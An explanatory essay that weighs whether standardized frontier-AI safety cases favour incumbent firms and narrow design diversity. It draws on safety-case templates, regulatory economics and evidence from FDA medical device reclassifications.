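# Do standardized AI safety cases entrench incumbents and narrow safety innovation?

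## What a standardized safety case is and what the question asks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The developer of a reactor, a railway or a driverless car writes one before a major decision, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. Researchers and companies are now adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify its own practices.

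A standardized safety case is one that a regulator, auditor or industry body expects in a common form, whether by law or by custom. A common form saves work and makes cases comparable. It may also suit the firms and designs that existed when it was written. The question is whether the form protects incumbents (firms that already have an approved or widely sold product in a market) against entrants (firms trying to bring their first product to that market), and whether good safety ideas fail because they do not fit it.

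### From a claim to a test result

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence establishes the facts, and can be a test score, a proof, an accident record or an expert's judgement. The argument explains why these facts are enough to support the claim, which a folder of test reports does not do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the case has to be about outcomes (the system is safe enough), not merely procedure (we ran the usual tests). The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

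*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example about hacking. The top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the paper breaks it into claims about specific ways of doing harm. One is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding flaws in critical national infrastructure. This claim is narrower but still hard to test, since nobody will allow the test to be run on a real power grid. The paper therefore substitutes capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to extract a hidden string of characters from a vulnerable computer system. The final claim is that the model did not score above the apprentice's baseline on these exercises, which can be checked in a test log.

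Each step down rests on an assumption. The exercises must resemble real attacks, and the testers must have tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues write many such assumptions into the case as separate claims. They also list ways a step could fail, which they call defeaters. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly.

They chose to argue that the model is not capable enough because this kind of argument is the simplest and best understood. For the strongest models, it lasted less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human guidance. A developer of such a model needs a different argument, for instance that its safeguards hold.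 The form of an argument can go out of date, which is the root of the worry about standardizing it.

### What a template adds, and how binding it can be

A template is a reusable outline of a safety case that fixes which claims the developer must make and what evidence supports them. The hacking example would become a template if the model's name and scores were left blank. Buhl and colleagues note that templates reduce the work of documentation. Templates also help reviewers, because two teams may otherwise mean quite different things by a "robustness claim," as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. But a developer who uses a template accepts its way of dividing up the problem. If a system is safe for a reason the template doesn't cover, the developer must argue for it outside the template or fit it into a section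 where it looks weak.

How much this matters depends on how binding the common form is, and there are four degrees of that.

The loosest form of standardization is a *shared vocabulary*. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), an international standard for assurance cases (which include safety cases), fixes the terms and overall structure. It sets no requirement on the quality of the contents and prescribes no notation. An engineer can describe any design in its terms. But it lists the developer's experience with a technology and the novelty of the argument among the factors that affect confidence, so a newcomer with a new kind of argument may have more convincing to do even when only the language is standardized.

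An *optional template* is a published outline that developers may use or ignore, as with the hacking example. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles published in 2020 by the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories, loosely resembles one. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. It requires a few particular documents, such as a log of hazards, but ANSI, the American standards institute, describes it as mandating no overall design process. Phil Koopman, an engineer who was a principal contributor to its content, told Mobility Engineering, "We're not standardizing the product." His *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) responds to the objection that the standard will lock in outdated technology. It says that the standard requires no specific technology, lets developers leave out topics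 that do not apply to their vehicle, and should be updated every year or two. Koopman is an interested party, but he describes the text fairly. The text does not determine how assessors will treat an unfamiliar vehicle.

With an *expected template*, a developer who departs from the common form has to explain why. Regulation of self-driving vehicles is moving toward this model. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving reports that the regulation is built around a safety case, and UN News (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. California's 2026 rules require applicants to submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operational readiness, according to Transport Topics. A template can also become expected through custom. If insurers or fleet buyers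 began to reject vehicles without a UL 4600 assessment, that standard would go from optional to expected with no change to its text.

The tightest degree is *approval by comparison*, where the applicant shows that its product is equivalent to one that the regulator has already accepted. Buhl and colleagues list comparison among the ways to argue for safety, alongside direct estimates of risk and adherence to guidelines. Lee and colleagues observe that AI developers often have to argue "no worse than baseline" because no firm standard of correct behaviour exists. The effect of this approach depends on what is compared. A common target for a self-driving car is to be at least as safe as a human driver, and a car of any design could meet it. If the applicant must instead show that its product works like an existing one, the existing design becomes the standard. This could lead to lock-in, where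 a design stays dominant because switching is costly, even if a better one exists.

### Prescriptive and goal-based rules

A prescriptive rule requires specific design features or tests, while a goal-based rule sets the level of safety that developers must show and lets them choose the means. Safety cases belong to the goal-based tradition. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the UN drafts on driverless systems rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

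Regulators often combine prescriptive rules with safety cases. California requires a safety case for heavy driverless trucks, but it also requires at least a million test miles, 200,000 of them in the state, before a truck can enter commercial service, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Any estimate of how much the safety case keeps small firms out of Californian trucking would have to exclude the cost of driving those miles.

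Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches for frontier AI. Specific rules are hard to update, can lock in poor practices, and give developers no reason to go beyond what the rules contain. However, showing compliance with a rule is often cheaper, and a rule gives more legal certainty. So the freedom that helps an unusual design may hurt a small firm, which has to build a bespoke argument and cannot be sure that the reviewer will accept it. A template lowers the cost of entry but narrows what a firm can comfortably submit, so it can make entry easier while reducing variety.

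The border between the approaches also shifts over time. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish guidance on the arguments they prefer. As the frontier advances, regulators could then turn the best practices found in safety cases into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Firms behind the frontier, many of them entrants, could then comply at lower cost, but they would have fewer ways to do so, and those would be based on what the leaders had done. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to a similar proposal from other AI researchers. It argues that a safety case is a living document for one system in one context, and that turning it into fixed standards removes the reason for having it. It also warns of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. The paper is right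 about what safety cases are for, but whether regulators and auditors keep to that purpose when they have many similar documents to review is an empirical question.

### Three claims inside one question

The fear that standardized safety cases entrench incumbents and narrow innovation combines three claims, and any of them can be true while another is false.

The *entry claim* is that fewer firms bring a first product to market. It would gain support if the number of first-time applicants fell after a common form became expected, but not in a comparable market without the form. Longer reviews for entrants than for incumbents with similar products would also support it. Steady or rising entry would count against it. The number of firms is weak evidence in frontier AI, because the cost of computing power and expertise already limits developers to a handful.

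The *similarity claim* is that designs become more alike. It concerns design diversity, which is how much the products on a market differ in how they are built, not how many there are. A hundred firms selling copies of one device would refute the entry claim but confirm the similarity claim. Supporting evidence would be a shrinking range of working principles, or longer approval times for novel designs than for familiar designs of equal risk. The claim would be weaker if designs in unregulated markets converged just as fast, because engineers often settle on one design without regulation.

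The *safety claim* is that the designs shut out would have been safer than those let in. This is the hardest claim to test, since a product that never reached the market has no accident record. Researchers have to look instead at designs that were sold in one country and blocked in another, or that a regulator admitted late, and whose records can therefore be checked. Fewer deaths or failures with these designs would support the claim. If they did worse, the barrier made people safer by keeping them out. A weaker version of the claim is that a mixed market may be safer than a uniform one even when no excluded product is safer than the rest, because products built alike can fail in the same way.

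### Where the evidence comes from, and how far it carries

There is little data of this kind on safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence even on whether such cases work. Better data comes from three American approval regimes.

Many medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, where the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices generally need full approval based on their own evidence. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route and then serve as a predicate for others.

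The maker of a new drug must show the FDA that the drug is safe and give substantial evidence that it works, normally through three phases of human trials. The maker of a generic copy only has to show that the copy matches the original.

The Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate, its approval of an aircraft design, once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the airworthiness standards. The manufacturer can later amend the certificate to cover a derivative model, parts of which may remain under older standards. The agency writes special conditions for novel features that the standards do not cover.

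None of these is a safety case regime, and the findings carry over to different extents. Any harm the 510(k) route does by rewarding resemblance to earlier devices should appear in full only where approval depends on such a comparison. A goal-based safety case doesn't require one, so an applicant with an unusual design can argue for it from scratch. The device evidence becomes relevant to an expected template if reviewers readily accept familiar arguments and question the rest. One could check this by seeing whether accepted cases in a field come to share one line of argument.

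Drug approval is relevant mainly as an example of how much evidence can cost. Large trials are expensive whatever the format of the dossier, and AI safety cases would impose a similar burden wherever they required long, costly testing. Entrants would face that burden even without a standard template.

The aircraft record shows the advantage of amending an old approval over seeking a new one, and goal-based rules do not remove that advantage. An AI developer with an accepted case could revise it for the next model, while an entrant would have to write one from scratch. The size of this advantage would depend on how soon a case expires. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues let a case cover a year's worth of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, beyond which the developer must prepare a new one. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many capabilities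 only after training, and that a company building on someone else's model may see it change without notice. An aircraft type can stay in production for decades on an amended certificate, but if AI cases become outdated within months, incumbents can reuse less of their old work. They would still have larger staffs to keep rewriting it.

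## What economic theory predicts

The economics of regulation offers several reasons why a common approval process might favour incumbents and two reasons why it might help entrants. Economists developed most of these ideas for drugs, medical devices and competing technologies, not for safety cases.

### Cost, delay and experience

A safety case may cost about the same for a system that will earn ten million dollars as for one that will earn a billion. It would then be largely a fixed cost, and other things being equal, compliance would take the largest share of revenue at the smallest firms and a steadily smaller share at larger ones.

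Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2024), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found instead that the share of the wage bill spent on regulatory work rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. They estimated this share by combining descriptions of the tasks in each occupation with data on whom US firms employ. Midsize firms had a share about 47% greater than the smallest firms and 18% greater than the largest. The average was between 1.3% and 3.3%, depending on how broadly they defined regulatory work.

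The paper attributes the fall to fixed costs, since large firms can hand compliance to specialists, and the rise to exemptions that shield small businesses from many rules. An exemption can therefore cancel the disadvantage of being small, but a firm that outgrows it faces the full cost of compliance before it has the scale to spread that cost. The figures may still understate the problem for entrants. They do not separately measure the cost of learning the rules and getting to know the regulator, and they omit firms that compliance costs kept from starting, because those firms have no wage bill.

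Time costs money too. The economist Parker Rogers sets out a model of this in Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, a study of medical devices. A firm in the model develops a product only if:

yearly profit × δ^t / (1 − δ) ≥ cost of delay + cost of required safety work + cost of raising money

Here t is the approval delay in years. The discount factor δ is the fraction of a product's value that remains after each year, given the risk that the product becomes obsolete. With a δ of 0.9, a two-year delay reduces the product's lifetime value by 19%, before counting any of the firm's expenses.

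That loss is proportionally the same for every firm, but financing costs differ between small and large firms. A firm must borrow whatever its own capital doesn't cover, and in the model the cost of outside money rises faster than the sum borrowed. An incumbent that can cover the whole bill from its own funds avoids this cost, while a small firm bears it on top of the cost of the delay. The amounts can be large. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage device firms, which reported an average cost of $24 million and ten months of delay for the 510(k) route. The firms supplied these figures themselves and had little reason to understate them.

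The delay also shrinks with experience. Rogers models it as a learning curve, t = β × T^(−γ), where β is the delay for a beginner, T is experience (1 for a firm with none) and γ is how fast firms learn. In Rogers's example, a beginner waits two years and a firm with one earlier product waits one year. If we continue that curve, the wait would be eight months for a third product and six for a fourth. Most of the advantage comes from having been through the process once, so an entrant that gets through its first approval catches up quickly.

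Entrants may not be able to overcome this by hiring people who know the process. Rogers cites reports from inexperienced firms that the experts they hired helped little and that they had to learn for themselves. When the FDA relaxed its rules for some devices, the least experienced firms responded most, which Rogers takes as a sign that regulatory knowledge stays inside firms. A regulator may also review a familiar firm faster because it is less uncertain about the firm's products. In the model, however, firms ignore the future value of what they learn. If investors counted that value, they would treat part of the cost of a first approval as an investment and fund more entrants than the model predicts.

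These effects can arise even when the regulator is neither biased nor captured by industry. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models an agency that learns about products as it reviews them and responds to pressure from consumers, while producers have no organized influence. In the model, firms that submit more applications can still expect quicker and likelier approval, even if their reputation for safety is below the industry average. Early entrants to a market also get faster reviews. A rule that treats every application alike can therefore produce results that look like favouritism.

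### Raising rivals' costs

Incumbents may also want a costly rule. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared two ways for a dominant firm to hurt its competitors. It can price below cost and hope to recover the losses once rivals have gone, which is expensive and uncertain. Or it can raise its rivals' costs, which sacrifices no short-run profit and benefits the firm even if every rival stays, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the market price rises. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. A safety case template based on what the leading developer already does would fit that description.

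Raising rivals' costs is profitable for a dominant firm if it raises the price the firm can charge for its current output by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. If a price increase reduces customers' purchases by about as many units as it adds to small rivals' production, then about half of any increase in the rivals' cost per unit is passed on in the price. For example, a rule that adds $10 a unit to the rivals' costs lets the dominant firm charge about $5 more, and the firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that.

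A safety case fits this arithmetic poorly. It is mostly a one-off cost for each system, so it barely changes a rival's cost of serving one more customer, and rivals that have already paid it have no reason to produce less. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. Salop and Scheffman do allow that a large enough rise in average costs makes some small firms leave and others never enter. That route is more plausible for safety cases, so an incumbent would gain mainly from a case so expensive that potential competitors give up.

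### Lock-in through early adoption

The mechanisms so far are about which firms survive. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) explains how a design can take over a market without any firm trying to exclude another. For example, on an island where cars have just arrived, drivers can choose either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. The winning side is unpredictable and may not be the better one, and small incentives will not get drivers to switch.

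In Arthur's formal version, two technologies each become more valuable as more people adopt them. Half the buyers prefer A's design, half prefer B's, and they arrive in random order. Suppose buyers who prefer B's design value it ten points more than A's, and each earlier adoption adds one point to a technology's value. If A gets more than ten adoptions ahead, these buyers choose A too, and B never sells again. In a long random sequence, one technology or the other is bound to gain a lead that large. If adoption instead makes a technology more expensive, as when good dam sites run out, the two continue to share the market.

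A standardized safety case could create this kind of feedback through paperwork alone. Each accepted case gives the next applicant with the same design a precedent to copy and reviewers practice in reading it, so the design becomes easier to approve even if it becomes no safer. A template written around that design gives it the same advantage as several earlier adoptions.

Nuclear power is the best-known historical example. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the dominance of light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, to the US Navy's decision to develop them for submarines. By the time competing designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched, although Cowan writes that it is considered inferior. It isn't clear that anyone could have known this early enough to affect the choice. In a 1954 cost comparison cited in Cowan's notes, a light-water design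 was cheapest, at 6.4 thousandths of a dollar per kilowatt-hour, just below a fast breeder at 6.5. The most expensive design was 10.3, and the engineer who made the comparison warned that even this gap might be within the margin of uncertainty. A regulator that writes a template while a technology is young also has to choose before it has the evidence to compare the options.

Economists disagree about how often lock-in preserves a worse design, because it depends on assumptions like those in Arthur's model, where buyers can't wait and nobody owns either technology. The owner of a better design could sell it cheaply to early buyers until it caught up, just as a rich developer could pay for the first few unusual safety cases and wait for reviewers to get used to them. But *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that expectations can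 worsen lock-in, because buyers avoid a technology they expect others to avoid, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo it. The danger for safety cases is therefore greatest where nobody owns a promising design, or where its owner can't afford to subsidize it.

### How a common form can help newcomers

If entrants suffer because knowledge of the process stays inside experienced firms, publishing that knowledge should help them. With a public template, a newcomer can learn at the outset what an incumbent learned by having earlier cases sent back, which shortens the beginner's delay in Rogers's learning curve.

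Evidence from banking hints that standardized templates could help smaller AI developers by clarifying terms. *Why Longer Regulations Aren't Necessarily More Complex* (HEC Paris, 2026) reports that large lenders struggle with the number of rules, while smaller banks have more trouble with concepts and definitions. A template that settles what counts as a hazard or an adequate test would address the smaller firms' difficulty. But if it does so in 400 pages of new requirements, it may leave every firm struggling with the number of rules. Incumbents also benefit from having reviewers who already know them, and a template can't give newcomers that advantage.

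Approval can also make an unfamiliar product easier to sell. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a firm that can test its product before submitting it and a regulator that can refuse it. Neither knows the product's true quality. The regulator's standard is higher than the firm's own, so the firm runs more tests than it would if it could sell freely.

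The extra tests help buyers even if they don't raise quality. Three successes in four trials and six in eight both give an estimated success rate of 75%, but in the model the variance of that estimate falls from 0.0375 to about 0.021. Buyers in the model learn about a product by using it and lose something by dropping it, so they tend to stay with what they have when they are unsure about the alternatives. When approval reduces that uncertainty, they move to better products sooner. A regulated product can even win customers from an unregulated one of equal quality that makes a better first impression, unless the difference in first impressions is large.

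Carpenter and colleagues compare products, rather than well-known and unknown firms. But buyers are least sure about products from unknown firms, so it is reasonable to infer that entrants have the most to gain. This benefit depends on buyers trusting the regulator and seeing the test results. If a safety case is confidential, or buyers regard it as a formality, an entrant would bear its cost without gaining credibility.

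Grennan and Town (2018), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found that testing kept some coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open, off the market but made the remaining ones easier to trust. Between 2004 and 2013, the United States required evidence that a stent worked, often from large trials, while European bodies certified only its safety. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. When a stent already sold in Europe was going through an American trial, European doctors used it more over time and their use became steadier. Stents without such trials showed neither change. Grennan and Town estimated that Europe would do best with trials at least 16 months longer than it required. The gain in trust may be smaller for AI, because heart specialists follow trial results closely, while a company buying an AI system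 may look only at the certificate.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these forces can combine. Suppose the law requires a safety case for every product. At first there is no template, so every firm has to write a bespoke case, which costs $20 million and takes nine months. Then the regulator publishes a template for the familiar design, which cuts the cost to $5 million and the time to three months. A novel design does not fit the template, so it still needs a bespoke case.

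An incumbent has a product worth $500 million and loses $10 million for each month of delay. An entrant has a product worth $50 million and loses $1 million a month.

| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Value of product | $500 million | $50 million |
| Templated case, familiar design | $5m + 3 × $10m = $35 million | $5m + 3 × $1m = $8 million |
| Bespoke case, novel design | $20m + 9 × $10m = $110 million | $20m + 9 × $1m = $29 million |
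| Extra burden of the novel design | $75 million | $21 million |
| Extra burden as a share of product value | 15% | 42% |

The template cuts the burden on an entrant with a familiar design from $29 million to $8 million. A firm with a product worth $20 million would have stayed out of the market before, but can now enter at a profit.

However, the entrant can come in only with the familiar design. Before the template, the two designs cost the same to approve, so firms could choose on merit. Now an entrant will build the novel design only if it expects that design to be worth at least $71 million, compared with $50 million for the familiar one. For the incumbent, the figures are $575 million and $500 million. Novel designs cost no more than before, but firms that would have built them now have a reason to switch. The template therefore increases the number of firms but reduces the range of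 designs.

The difference between 15% and 42% comes entirely from the cost of writing the case. Six more months of delay reduce the product's value by 12% for either firm, but the additional $15 million of work equals 3% of the value of the incumbent's product and 30% of the entrant's. Faster review of unusual cases would therefore help both firms equally relative to product value, while a grant towards writing them would help entrants far more. Financing widens the gap further, because the entrant has $10 million of its own, which covers the templated case, but would have to raise at least another $10 million for the bespoke one.

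### Why safety for outsiders drops out of the sum

Suppose the novel design is also safer and would spare people who neither buy nor sell the product $100 million of harm. Society would gain $100 million if the entrant spent an extra $21 million, but the entrant's calculation doesn't change because those people don't pay it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fabricated intimate images, so the cost of developing a product does not reflect its cost to society. A developer that holds a model back for more testing also risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

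The firm does recover some of the benefit when its customers are the ones at risk. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on an AI model bear safety costs of their own, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and competition among them generally increases the developer's investment in safety. If business customers would pay an extra $25 million for the novel design, the entrant would build it. But they would be paying for their own safety, and the $100 million would still not affect the entrant's decision.

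Legal liability could make firms account for harm to outsiders, but Rogers's model predicts that it improves safety more at large firms. A small entrant can't pay out more than it owns, so bankruptcy protects it from the largest claims. Rogers also notes that compliance with FDA rules has given device makers a defence in court. If following an AI safety case template gave a similar defence, the familiar design would have a legal advantage as well as its $21 million head start.

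A template can also lead firms to stop trying once they meet its requirements. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that meets its customers' visible requirements and then prevents only as much harm as the threat of penalties makes worthwhile. In their numerical example, the risk of harm starts at 60%. The vendor reduces it to 37% when customers find it hard to switch and there are no independent audits. Easier switching lowers the risk to 27%, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a template improves safety mainly when someone other than the vendor can check what the vendor reports in it.

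### What would reverse the result

The most important assumption in the example is that firms would otherwise have to write a bespoke case. If the alternative is no safety case at all, the template costs the entrant $8 million instead of saving it $21 million, and some small firms will stay out of the market. Much of the disagreement about whether templates help small firms comes from comparing them with different alternatives.

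A required safety case can also help an entrant by making it credible. Suppose customers don't trust unknown firms, so the entrant's product is worth $10 million without an approved case and $50 million with one. The entrant then earns $42 million after paying for the template, compared with $10 million in a market with no requirement. This assumes that newcomers start at a disadvantage on safety, which may not be true in AI. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) presents a model in which an incumbent risks its reputation if its language model isn't safe enough, while a new company can avoid such damage more easily and so can enter more easily. A safety case that held every company to the same standard would remove that advantage.

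With a three-month review, a templated case must also cost less than $26 million for an entrant to be better off than under the old system. Regulators tend to add requirements after accidents, and if these pushed the cost above $26 million, the template would reduce both entry and diversity.

The effect on diversity depends on how badly the novel design fits the template. If its developer could reuse most of the template, so that the case cost $8 million and took the same three months, the entrant's penalty would drop from $21 million to $3 million, or 6% of the product's value. Few good ideas would fail because of a penalty that small. Developers would also build a novel design that customers valued enough, even if it fit the template badly.

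The example also covers only one round of approvals. If the regulator published the first accepted case for a novel design as a second template, later firms could follow at the lower price and variety might recover. But the first firm would have paid $21 million extra for a template its competitors could use for free, so each developer would prefer to let another go first. If the regulator kept the case confidential, the first firm would keep its advantage and become the incumbent for the new design.

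## Entry and invention when medical device rules changed

The FDA has several times moved a type of medical device from one kind of review to another while leaving similar devices under their existing review. Comparing the two groups gives economists one of the few direct tests of whether a common route to approval keeps newcomers out.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I is for low-risk products such as tongue depressors, and most of their makers only have to register their facilities and follow general rules. Class II is for moderate-risk devices, which usually take the 510(k) route. Class III is for devices that pose high risks or that the agency knows too little about, and their makers generally need premarket approval, based on clinical evidence about the device itself. Few devices go through premarket approval. *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower,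 Meer and Denend, 2010) counts 15 original approvals in 2009, compared with about 3,000 510(k) clearances.

### What each change of class compares

A move from Class III to Class II replaces clinical trials with a comparison to a device already on sale. Makers of soft contact lenses, for example, once had to submit their own clinical evidence, but after the FDA moved these lenses to Class II, a new maker could instead show that its lens was substantially equivalent to an existing one. The move therefore lets us compare approval by comparison, the tightest kind of template, with a heavier review of each product on its own evidence. If the template were worse for newcomers, entry should fall after the move.

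Moving a device from Class II to Class I removes the required comparison with a predicate device and replaces it with little else. If having to resemble a predicate is itself a barrier, entry should rise.

Neither move is a test of a template against a goal-based safety case. Besides changing the form of the argument, the move to Class II reduces the amount of evidence required and typically adds "special controls", such as published guidance or performance standards for that type of device. Any of these changes could cause a rise in entry.

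Rogers studied twelve device types that the FDA moved to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion devices. The FDA moved products like hospital beds and ventilator tubing to Class I in two batches, in 1996 and 1998.

Rogers left out the moves to Class II that manufacturers had petitioned for. Patenting on those devices jumped in the same year as the announcement, probably because firms asked for the change when they already had something to sell. The FDA's own decisions were harder to predict. The agency took ten years to announce the change for contact lenses, largely because the data it needed belonged to the manufacturers.

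### How the study isolates the effect

Patents and new products might have increased anyway, so Rogers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose submissions for a reclassified device rise from one a year to five, while those for similar devices rise from one to two. The first group gained four and the second gained one, so the estimated effect of reclassification is three. In regression form:

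outcome = device effect + year effect + β × reclassified + error

"Reclassified" is 1 for a device once its class has changed and 0 otherwise. The device effect accounts for permanent differences between devices, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all devices at once. β measures the remaining difference in the outcome associated with reclassification.

Rogers used a "stacked" design, building a separate data set for each event, with its own controls, and then pooling the data sets. This keeps a device reclassified in 1994 from serving as a control for one reclassified in 2002 while still responding to its own reclassification. Twelve events are too few for the usual way of calculating margins of error, so Rogers based the margins on how much the control devices fluctuated.

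The result depends on which devices count as similar to the reclassified ones, and Rogers tried three comparison groups. The preferred one matches each reclassified device to two that never changed class but had similar averages over the previous five years. The second uses devices from the same area of medicine, for example comparing daily-wear contact lenses, which changed class, with extended-wear lenses, which did not. The third uses devices that the FDA reclassified after the study period, on the reasoning that they were already nearly eligible. The reclassified devices and their matched controls followed similar paths for a decade before the change, as they should if the controls are good.

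### Entry after the move to Class II

Device submissions rose by about 315% relative to the matched controls, from roughly one to four a year per device type. Patents rose by about 140%, from eight a year to twenty. Submissions rose immediately, partly because firms already had products that had not been worth the cost of the old review. Patents rose gradually over several years, as one would expect if firms were starting new research.

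After the rules changed, firms that had never submitted a device to the FDA entered at a rate 600% higher, though from a very low base. The rate rose from 0.07 firms a year per device type, or one every fourteen years, to about one every two years. Across all twelve device types, the change brought in about five more first-time firms a year. The effect held up under every estimation method Rogers tried.

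Experienced firms' rate of entry also rose, from 0.28 to about 1.66 firms a year. Rogers calls these firms incumbents because they had already submitted other devices, but they were also entrants in the reclassified market. Complete beginners made up 20% of entrants before the change and about 23% after it. By this measure, the lighter route let in many more firms of both kinds and hardly changed the mix. Patent records show a larger shift towards newcomers, whose numbers rose by 164%, while the increase among experienced firms was too small to distinguish from chance.

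The new manufacturers seem to have been independent companies. To see whether established manufacturers had set up subsidiaries to avoid liability, Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found only one subsidiary. Larger companies bought just two of the 20 over the next thirteen years.

Among firms with some record at the FDA, the least experienced quarter increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced quarter by about 50%. This fits the learning curve in Rogers's model, since a firm that already knows the process gains less when the process gets easier. Patenting also rose most among the smallest third of firms, but Rogers had asset data only for publicly listed companies, so this group leaves out the typical start-up.

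These results count against the simplest form of the entry claim. When approval by comparison replaced clinical trials, more firms entered the market, and inexperienced firms responded most strongly. An AI developer that would otherwise face an expensive custom review might benefit from a template in the same way. The results don't show how a template would affect a developer that would otherwise face no review.

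### Invention and variety

Rogers found that after the move to Class II, later patents cited new patents about three times as often as before, and the estimated market value of new patents doubled. If approval by comparison made products alike, we would expect more imitation instead. The market value is estimated from how much a company's share price rose when the patent office announced the patent, so this measure too covers only listed companies.

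Rogers also used software that sorts patents into topics by the words they share. After the move to Class II, patents grew most in topics such as catheters and delivery systems, and polymers and coatings. Rogers reads this as wider product variety, with more devices that surgeons can insert through small openings or that the body tolerates well. The growth is good evidence that inventors worked on new things but weaker evidence that designs became more diverse, because rapid growth in two or three topics could leave a market more concentrated than before.

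A better measure for the similarity claim is the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. These increased as well, although the estimate is imprecise under one of the two methods. So a route that rewards similarity to existing devices seems to have coincided with more novelty, at least compared with one that required trials. A firm can cite a predicate to get its device cleared and still improve the device's material or how a surgeon inserts it.

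Rogers states that all these devices belonged to established types, and that the estimates are about improving existing technology, not radically new products. The sample excluded devices with no predicate. The estimates therefore provide evidence about variety within a template but very little about designs that a template leaves out, which the similarity claim is mainly about.

### Taking the comparison away

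The move to Class I was a smaller change and had smaller effects. Makers of most Class I devices don't have to submit anything, so Rogers could count entrants only through patents. The number of new firms patenting rose by 72%, from 7.5 a year to nearly 13.

That figure is much less secure than the one for Class II. With an alternative estimator, the effect is about as large but no longer statistically significant. It shrank to about 10% when Rogers used logarithms, which reduce the weight of a few very active device types. Total patenting rose by around 60%, but not significantly compared with the matched controls, and the increase disappeared when Rogers counted only patents that the patent office classes as medical and excluded drugs.

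A later batch of device types gives a clearer sign that the comparison itself had been holding firms back. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. The number of new firms patenting in those types nearly doubled within two years, from about 12 a year. In the two years after the 1990s changes, it had risen by a statistically insignificant 14%. Rogers suggests that the 2015 change worked better because it removed the cost of clearance without exposing firms to more lawsuits.

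Prices also fell after the moves to Class I in the 1990s. Rogers reports a 32% drop in what insurers paid for outpatient procedures that used the devices, but the underlying estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is a drop of about 27%. When human coders rather than a language model matched devices to procedures, the drop was closer to 13%. A fall in prices is plausible, since these were generic products and more firms could now sell them, but the main estimate covers only fifteen device types and two years of prices before the change. Prices did not change noticeably after the switch from Class III to Class II.

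### What happened to injuries

Rogers states in the abstract that severe adverse events did not increase, but the results for the move to Class II are less reassuring. Relative to the matched controls, reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year for each device type, from an average of 0.25, and deaths rose by about 0.9, from 0.08. The rise in hospitalizations is statistically significant, and the rise in deaths is borderline. The other two control groups show similar increases in hospitalizations but with wider margins of error, which is why Rogers calls the overall finding inconsistent. However, one of the alternative methods gives a significant increase with all three control groups.

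The rise in injuries doesn't show that the devices became more dangerous, because injuries would also rise if far more patients received equally safe devices. Rogers needed the injury rate per procedure, but could link only three of the twelve device types to procedure records. The data can't distinguish between more use, worse products, and faults that new devices copied from their predicates. In a rough cost-benefit calculation, Rogers allows for about one extra death a year per device type, valued at $10.8 million, against $32 million in benefits from new patents.

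After the move to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71% and deaths by perhaps 40 to 70%, relative to the levels predicted from the control devices. The share of device types with at least one patent mentioning safety in a given year roughly doubled, and recalls fell by about half in the long run.

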